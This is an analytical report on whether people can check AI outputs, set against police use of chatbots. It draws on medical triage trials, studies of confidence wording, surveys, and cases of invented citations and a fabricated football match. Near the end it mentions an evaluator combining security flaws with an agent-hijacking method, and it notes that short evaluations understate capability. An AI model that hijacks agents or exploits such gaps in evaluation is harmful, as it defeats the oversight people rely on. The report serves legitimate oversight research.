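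In both experiments, the judges lacked the text but could have understood it. A genuine quote can make up for a missing text much more easily than for missing expertise. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) came closer to testing missing expertise by having weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate led to better results than the judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see the source text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

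Researchers can test whether help works by giving judges questions whose answers only the researchers know. For outputs that no expert can check, they have to assume that the help still works, and Wen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that people will notice if it doesn't. How serious this is for the force depends on the task. Someone can usually settle a dispute about a summary by checking the original statement. But if two models disagree about which of two children an officer should visit first, there may be nothing in either report that settles it.

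## Experiments on whether users can judge and use the outputs

Once a tool is in use, its users, rather than a panel of experts, decide whether to rely on each output. Relins and Birks say human review is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings, but they think it makes no sense for many of the tasks that police forces want to hand over to AI.

An officer can review a face match without repeating the machine's work, because she knows roughly how often the system errs and adds facts that it doesn't have, such as where the suspect was that day. But a chatbot that analyses a case does the officer's own job. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in its analysis, she must already know the right analysis or derive it herself, and either way the chatbot saves her no work. They conclude that a police force can gain the promised productivity only to the extent that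 it relaxes the review.

### Outputs that are cheaper to check than to produce

Suppose a chatbot condenses a 400-page case file into two pages with 30 statements, each supported by a quotation and a page number. If looking up a quotation takes a minute, an officer can check all 30 in half an hour, whereas reading the whole file at two minutes a page would take more than 13 hours. The officer can therefore catch an invented quotation without already knowing the file or reading all of it.

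Suppose page 312 records that a neighbour saw the suspect across town that evening, and the summary leaves this out. All 30 quotations are genuine, and the officer will find the omission only if she reads page 312. If she reads 40 pages at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it. Searching for the suspect's name might be faster, but a search only finds what she thinks to look for.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a study of medical summaries by GPT-4, an old model. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, although the average potential harm was low. Looking up quotations would help users catch the hallucinations but not the omissions.

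A user who already knows the right answer can still benefit from the tool, contrary to another assumption behind the dilemma. For example, an officer who interviewed a witness yesterday knows what a summary of the interview should contain. She might need 20 minutes to write it but only two to check a chatbot's draft.

| Output | How a user can check it | Is checking cheaper than producing it? |
|---|---|---|
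| Quotation with a page number | Look up the page | Yes |
| Staff rota that has to meet fixed rules | Go through the rules | Yes |
| Computer code | Run it with automated tests | Usually, for faults that the tests cover |
| Summary of an interview that the user conducted | Compare it with memory and notes | Usually |
| Summary of a file that the user hasn't read | Read the file | Yes for what the summary includes, no for what it omits |
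| Ranking of reports about children at risk | Assess every report again | No |

Another gap in Relins and Birks's argument is that people can sometimes recognise a right answer they couldn't have produced, such as a name they had been trying to remember. If users could do this with a chatbot's suggestions, they could review its work without redoing it. Researchers can test this by giving people a tool and counting how often they reach the right answer.

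### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial of this kind at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK what they would do about symptoms described in ten written scenarios. Each participant answered for up to two scenarios. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and each scenario included irrelevant details that participants had to filter out.

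Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 answers.

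When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with chatbots, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition 34.5% of the time, the control group did so about 48% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

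The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to be correct. But this doesn't obviously explain why people with a search engine beat people with a chatbot, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

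### How the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the share fell from about 95% to about 69% in conversation, then to less than 34.5% in participants' own answers. So roughly a quarter of the right answers were lost before the model replied, and at least half of the rest between its reply and the participant's answer. These fractions are rough, partly because a participant who asked only whether to see a doctor might never have prompted the model to name a condition.

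The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong between user and model. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. A doctor would normally ask questions to get the missing information, because patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

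The models also responded badly to some messages. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

The larger loss, from model to user, bears on the review dilemma because the right answer was often on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been nearly as accurate. The participants were therefore not much good at recognising right answers that they couldn't produce, as Relins and Birks would predict.

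The exceptions included some participants who noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, and one who seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions. Others relied on the model's manner, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether a developer could predict such failures without recruiting 1,298 people. They added both tests after registering the plan for the main trial, to help explain its results.

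For the first, they took 236 questions about the same ten conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Some of the exam scores are imprecise because they are based on few questions, such as the six about tinnitus.

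The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

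Simulated patients would still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as people, because a developer could adjust for their higher scores. Bean and colleagues measured this with a regression slope. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, people do too. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models, and for naming conditions they were close to zero or negative. The uncertainty is large because there were only ten scenarios per model. For Command R+, the slope for naming conditions was −0.01 ± 0.51, so the simulated patients might have some predictive value that the trial was too small to detect. They might also predict people's results better with a different model or a better prompt, but testing that would require another comparison with people.

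Testing with people was also fairly cheap. Participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. The article in *Nature Medicine* appeared sixteen months later, but a developer testing its own product can use the results without waiting for publication.

### What may have changed with newer models

The trial was limited in that it used written cases, its participants weren't ill or frightened, and all ten conditions were fairly common. Bean and colleagues warn that their results are a lower bound, because newer models are likely to know more medicine. They think it is unclear whether real users would benefit from this, or whether the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it would just grow.

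Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so the 34.5% figure is weak evidence of how well people would do with today's tools. Several tests of newer models without human users suggest that some of the same problems remain. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than was needed.

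A better model could also get more of the relevant information from users by asking the right questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tried four scripted cases on models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In one case, the patient first says he is throwing up and may have food poisoning. He later reveals that he has diabetes and skipped his insulin, so he may have ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study.

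In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. All three gave warning signs, but a patient who took the food-poisoning advice and closed the chat would not have mentioned their diabetes.

The researchers then added an instruction to ask a few urgent questions first. After that, no model gave early home-care advice, but only one of the three asked about illnesses or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. The instruction was more reliable at delaying advice than at getting the models to ask the decisive question. Twelve conversations based on four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

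Larger tests with simulated consultations found similar faults. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5. Most of them commonly failed to cover the patient's medical history, and models often didn't follow up on unclear answers. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), reviewers examined 943 failed consultations by somewhat older models. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it had enough information but gave a vague answer.

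### A trial in which students did better with a chatbot

Medical students in Germany benefited much more from GPT-4o than the Oxford participants did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 students on three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use ChatGPT as well as websites and books, and the rest could use anything except a language model. The students with ChatGPT got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. They also did better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time, but the difference is only 6 answers out of 102.

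The researchers removed most of the ways information could be lost between user and model. Students had to enter a standard prompt and the complete text of the case, and staff made them do it again if they left anything out. The prompt asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. Students could then ask follow-up questions, and half did.

The average also doesn't show that ChatGPT made students less accurate on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 had the right diagnosis before using the model and 18 had it afterwards. ChatGPT had usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood or adolescence, and the number of students who gave that answer rose from 1 to 13.

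Two students avoided the mistake by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease, then kept their original answer. They knew enough to see that the age limit would decide the diagnosis. Across all three cases, Roemer and colleagues counted overreliance in 8 of the 29 instances in which the model's main suggestion was wrong. That count may be too low, because 13 students ended up with the juvenile diagnosis in this case alone.

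The students also became less able to tell when they were right. Without ChatGPT, the more confident a student was, the more likely the answer was to be correct. After they used it, their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but confidence no longer predicted whether an answer was correct. A supervisor who asked these students how sure they were would have learned little about which answers to check.

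### What training contributed

Neither trial can show that the students' medical education caused the difference between the two trials' results. The students had more medical knowledge than the Oxford participants, but they also had a standard prompt, staff who checked their input and a different kind of question to answer. Roemer and colleagues think the prompt and the complete case information probably helped. They didn't record how often students first entered the information incorrectly, which would have shown how much the supervision mattered.

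Medical training alone isn't enough for people to use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In an earlier trial, students' accuracy on the same three rheumatology cases didn't improve significantly when they used Ada, a symptom checker. The quality of the model therefore seems to matter as well as the procedure.

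Roemer and colleagues also cite more encouraging results with trained users. In a large study of primary care in Kenya, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors when an AI system supported them. In another trial, doctors with intermediate experience in endocrinology did better with a model than the model did alone, but lung specialists did not.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of procedure, researchers would need to test both students and members of the public, each with and without the standard prompt and supervised input. If the public did nearly as well as students when someone made sure the model had all the facts, developers could achieve much of the benefit through better design. If the public still chose badly among the model's suggestions, the tool would remain risky for people without the relevant knowledge.

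A police force that wants summaries of case files can set the instruction in advance and upload the whole file, so its officers, unlike either group, don't have to decide which facts to pass on. But they still have to judge the summaries, and the wording of an answer can make that harder.

### Length and confident wording

People generally overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are, according to UC Irvine (2025), where Mark Steyvers led experiments on the subject. He and his colleagues distinguish two problems. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, as measured by the probabilities it calculates internally. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the model can.

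Suppose a model's internal confidence averages 70% over 100 answers, but its users' confidence in them averages 85%. The calibration gap is 15 percentage points. A general warning might close the gap by bringing the users' average down to 70%, but if they then feel 70% sure of every answer, it hasn't helped with discrimination, because they still can't tell which ones to check.

Steyvers and his colleagues showed people answers with explanations of different lengths and degrees of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when they didn't make the answers more accurate. People were also more confident when the wording was more certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the researchers therefore considered a simple rule for choosing the wording. With p as the model's internal confidence, and two thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the explanation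 would use

- low-confidence wording if p ≤ θ₁;
- medium-confidence wording if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂;
- high-confidence wording if p > θ₂.

With thresholds of 50% and 80%, for example, a model that was 60% confident would use the medium wording. The researchers simulated the rule by taking judgments that people had already made and keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, which is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a tool that followed the rule, and users might react differently once they learned what its phrases meant.

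The same wording may affect people differently when it comes from a machine. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* cites an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same answer.

### Incomplete questions

Steyvers's rule would be an improvement only if models' answers don't already indicate uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once without a crucial detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible reply would be to ask which chief the user meant.

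The models responded to 33.7% of the incomplete questions with a request for clarification or a refusal to answer. Of their answers to the rest, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Fewer than 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated the models' assumptions, either of which would have let users spot a misunderstanding.

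Hedging was a poor guide to accuracy. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the wrong one would have the more doubtful wording 56% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.56). Guessing would give 50%. A user who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would therefore have missed most of the errors.

The researchers told the models to answer concisely and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level, so the leading commercial products may ask for clarification more often. The study also had no human users, so it shows only that the wording revealed little. Steyvers and his colleagues found in their experiments that people rely on wording anyway.

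### Corrections that readers miss

It also matters whether a reply clearly corrects a user's false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into requests for help, such as one from a student who wants search terms for an exam topic. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, pushed back against the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. They often did so indirectly, such as by calling it an oversimplification, and 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

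The researchers then showed replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant saw five replies of a single type and rated how accurate the student's statement was before and after reading each reply. The types were explicit correction, indirect correction, agreement followed by indirect correction, and agreement alone.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably changed people's minds in the right direction. Even after explicit corrections, English speakers called the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After an indirect correction, both figures were about 29%. Replies to requests of this kind averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

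Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect correction significantly changed beliefs. The researchers had expected results closer to those for English and German speakers, and they note that the Chinese-speaking participants were more highly educated. If they divided the 300 people evenly, there were only about 25 for each combination of language and reply, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds a product around it.

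All the participants were paid online workers, and real students might read more carefully or less carefully. Still, the results show a weakness in tests that only record whether a model pushes back. Such a test would count an indirect correction in line 30 as a success, even though most English and German speakers in the experiment would not have rejected the false statement.

### Explanations designed for checking

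Clearer explanations might help users spot the wrong step in a model's reasoning. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a format for this purpose that breaks the reasoning into separate steps, each with all the information needed to check it. Users can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and correct it if it is wrong.

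He tested the format on 80 people using school-level math word problems. Each person saw four answers from Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong, and had to decide which were right. About half of the participants saw the new format, and the others saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as rated by participants (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
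| Ease of use, as rated by participants (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People found the new format more useful and easier to use, and both differences were statistically significant. But they judged the answers slightly less accurately, though chance could explain the difference. Guessing at random would have given an accuracy of 50%, so neither group did very well, even on sums they could have worked out themselves.

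Schröppel suggests that the length of the new explanations, which were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, may have cancelled out their benefits. He also excluded people who repeatedly copied text from the questions or answers, to stop them from using other tools. Real users could use a calculator or a second chatbot, so they might do better. A format that doesn't help with short sums might still help with a long document, where most of the work is finding the relevant page.

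A developer that only asked users for their opinions would have concluded that the new format was an improvement. Similarly, 97.1% of the rheumatology students said they would use ChatGPT again, although its answers had led several of them to abandon a correct diagnosis. To find out whether people can judge outputs, testers need to include some they know are wrong and count how often users catch them.

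A police force could do this with closed cases that experienced detectives know well. It could have the chatbot summarise the files, then remove an important fact from half of the summaries. Officers who had never seen the files would review the summaries under normal time pressure, while a second group wrote their own from scratch. If the reviewers caught most of the omissions in much less time than the second group needed, the dilemma wouldn't be a serious obstacle for this use. If they caught them only by taking about as long as the second group, Relins and Birks would be right about the dilemma.

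## Surveys and case records of how people check outputs

An experiment with planted omissions would show how well officers catch errors when checking is their whole task, but on an ordinary shift they may not check at all. Surveys and chat logs give some idea of how often people check outputs, and court and police records show what can happen when trained people don't.

### What people say they do

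*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Almost all lived in Germany or Switzerland, and five had never used a language model. Of the other 187, 38% said they always verify a model's output, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do.

Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their own university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew about hallucinations, so the general public may well be less careful. The researchers call the study qualitative and treat the percentages as tendencies.

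The written answers suggest that the percentages overstate how often participants check outputs. Some participants who said they always verify also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. The survey asked about hallucinations and included an example of one, so participants could easily guess which answer sounded responsible. The example also changed some participants' views while they were answering. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

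Verifying an answer can also involve very little checking. One participant checks only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", and another follows a gut instinct. These habits would catch an absurd answer but not a fluent, plausible one. Gut instinct probably works better on familiar subjects. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 interviews about ChatGPT. Most people could judge ChatGPT's accuracy when they knew the subject, while others relied on outside sources.

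Academics also give survey answers that are hard to reconcile. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, surveyed 94 researchers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 87% of them claimed they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copy and paste ready-made reference entries without checking them. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29% gave both answers. Some of them may have meant entries from a library database, which are safer than a chatbot's. But database entries can also be wrong, and a reference pasted in unread may be one that a chatbot suggested.

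Checking appears to be less common in surveys of employees and the wider public. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on outputs without checking their accuracy. Over half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on outputs too much. The 66% may include employees who only sometimes skip the check, which could explain why it is so much higher than the 11% who never verify in the smaller survey. In that survey, people who check selectively or never check add up to 62%, which is close to KPMG's figure.

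Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by EY, another accounting firm, in which 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. That is lower than the 38% in their own, mostly German sample who said they *always* do. Differences in wording and recruitment could explain the gap, so none of these figures is a good estimate of how often people check.

### What people do in the chat

A log of what users typed avoids the problem of flattering answers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The researchers associate 24 behaviours with using AI well, 11 of which can be seen in a chat. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, recorded which of the 11 appeared in each conversation. Three of them concern checking: questioning Claude's reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context.

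In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

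One explanation is that people see less need to check a document that looks finished. That would be a problem for a police force, because a summary with headings and page numbers looks finished. Anthropic also gives other explanations that the data can't rule out. Accuracy may matter less for many artifacts, such as the layout of an app, and users may test a program by running it, which wouldn't show up in the chat.

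Users who kept refining an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who didn't. Anthropic therefore recommends staying in the conversation, although it says the link is only a correlation. A longer conversation also gives the user more chances to question something.

The study left out very short exchanges, and Anthropic thinks its users are probably early adopters. More importantly, the log would not show whether an officer had checked a summary against the paper file or her memory of the interview. Surveys probably overstate checking, and logs miss much of it. Neither records whether the outputs were right, so accepting a correct answer without question counts the same as accepting a false one.

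### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the opposing lawyers and the court challenged these decisions, the two lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge punished them for failing to make sure their filing was accurate and for continuing to defend the fake decisions after they were challenged.

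Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on material an AI tool had made up. This is usually a fake citation, but it can be an invented quotation or argument. An accusation by the other side isn't normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI.

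*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. But many involve people with legal training. In October 2025, when the database had 324 American cases, Cronkite News (2025) attributed 189 to people representing themselves, 128 to lawyers and two to judges.

The review dilemma doesn't excuse these lawyers, because checking whether a decision exists is far quicker than redoing the research. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed a limited research subscription, but they could have asked a law library. People without a lawyer have a better excuse because, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

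People who pay for a specialised tool still need to check its output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool made by Westlaw, a major legal publisher, without confirming them. It also cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

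A Florida rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires people who file court documents to certify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule. Such rules make it easier to punish people who don't check. But a certification is a self-report, like a survey answer, and a lawyer in a hurry can sign one without checking the citations.

### A football match that never took place

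West Midlands Police made a similar mistake before a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Officers were researching Maccabi's earlier European matches to assess the risk of disorder, and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot produced a reference to a match against West Ham that never took place. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* reports that the force put the claim in a report without further checks. Police used it to help justify banning Maccabi's supporters from the Aston Villa game.

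The officers who gathered the information and whoever approved the report should have caught this. Checking a list of West Ham's past fixtures would have been enough. Instead, the error came out when the ban became a national controversy and MPs asked how it had happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to Steerpike, a column in the *Spectator*.

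In January 2026, Guildford corrected himself and apologised. In a letter quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he said that he had honestly believed his earlier account, and that he had learned of Copilot's role while the force was preparing its response to an inquiry by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate. If so, the head of the force didn't know that his officers were using a chatbot for intelligence work. Relins and Birks warned that staff adopt these tools on their own, as seems to have happened here, and a force can't test uses it doesn't know about.

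The false match was only part of the case for the ban, so Copilot's error alone does not explain the ban. The inspectorate had recordings of police meetings and about 200 documents to consider. According to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the inspectorate's letter to the Home Secretary gave only preliminary views. The confirmation bias mentioned in that headline could help explain why nobody looked up the match, since people are slower to question a claim that supports what they already think.

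### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to an Australian government department on the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers should have caught these errors before delivering the report, and the department could have caught them before publishing it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them after the report was public. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

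In all three examples, someone outside the organisation who had a reason to look closely exposed the problem. Opposing lawyers want to win, MPs were investigating a controversial decision, and Rudge knew the subject, but most documents never get readers with such motives or knowledge.

### Why the records give no error rate

Charlotin doesn't think 2,334 cases is a lot, "all things considered". In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, disagrees about how serious the problem is. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026 his tracker had 100 entries, some of them only suspected cases.

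The counts can't settle this disagreement because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. The invented figures below show how different situations could produce the same record.

| | Filings written with AI | Filings with invented material | Share of those that enter the record | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare and usually caught | 2 million | 4,000 (0.2%) | 60% | 2,400 |
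| Errors are common and nearly always missed | 2 million | 240,000 (12%) | 1% | 2,400 |
| AI use is far more common, errors are very rare | 20 million | 4,000 (0.02%) | 60% | 2,400 |

The error rate in the second row is 600 times the rate in the third, but a researcher who has only the last column can't tell the two rows apart.

Many errors go unrecorded. Even when a judge notices a fake citation, the decision may be hard to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the databases that researchers search.

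The missing numbers also make it hard to compare groups. Lee classifies 64% of his entries as people representing themselves and 18% as lawyers, but warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. Stanford CIS, a research centre, found that the lawyers in 114 cases came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. These lawyers may check less, have less help, or handle more of the kinds of case that end up in the record.

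Trends in the number of cases are also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19%. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. He may be right, but it could also come from judges who no longer mention fake citations, or from errors that are harder to spot. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports one legal scholar's warning that the risks now go beyond invented material. If a chatbot cites a real decision but misstates the court's reasoning, a quick search will confirm that the decision exists, but somebody has to read it to find the mistake.

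Probably the most serious bias in case records is that they over-represent errors that are easy to prove, such as a reference to a court decision or a football match that doesn't exist. A summary that leaves out the fact that a witness was without their glasses is much less likely to appear in any database, because the reader would have to check the original statement to notice the omission.

Public complaints provide broader evidence but have the same gaps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots by type of risk. Problems with validity and reliability were the most common. Developers can learn from these complaints what annoys people who post on Reddit, but not which errors users fail to notice.

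### A count with a denominator

Scientific papers are one of the few places where researchers can count both the errors and all the items that could have contained one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large academic databases, used a language model to set aside references to things like websites, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

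Typing errors and obscure journals had always caused some failed matches, so a title they couldn't find wasn't necessarily invented. To account for this, they used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase. For example, if 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now, they would attribute the additional 0.4% of references to AI.

By August 2025, the increase in invented references equaled 0.39% of all references on arXiv, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences and law. The increase was 0.27%, or about one reference in 370, in a sample from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. The invented references were spread across many papers, with few in each, so a few careless authors can't explain them. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more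 invented references, which supports the view that AI was the main cause.

These are probably underestimates, since the method finds only titles that don't exist and misses real papers cited for something they don't contain. They also don't measure how often models invent references. In earlier experiments, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. The much lower figures in real papers could mean that most authors check what a chatbot suggests, or that most references never came from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues can't tell which from the 111 million references they studied.

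Zhao and colleagues measured how many invented references got past the people who review papers. arXiv's moderators, whose job isn't to audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%. The researchers also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references until journals published them. Editors and peer reviewers had a chance to object before publication, but 85.3% of the invented references remained.

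## Testing by outside evaluators, volunteers and the public

Opposing lawyers, MPs and an academic caught the invented court decisions, the imaginary match and the false references only after the documents were in use. Developers can ask outsiders to look for faults earlier. They give specialists access to an unreleased model for a few days or weeks, and let much larger groups attack a model, try it out or vote on its answers.

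### Specialists with early access

Some of these specialists work for governments. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and used it to learn how the system worked. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Its team first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

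Most other evaluators are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. They often have to work fast. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" because they have all the bargaining power.

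A short test can make a model look less capable than it is. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million on a set of hacking tasks, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Evaluators who run out of time can report which tasks the model completed, but they can't tell whether it would still have failed the others with a bigger budget.

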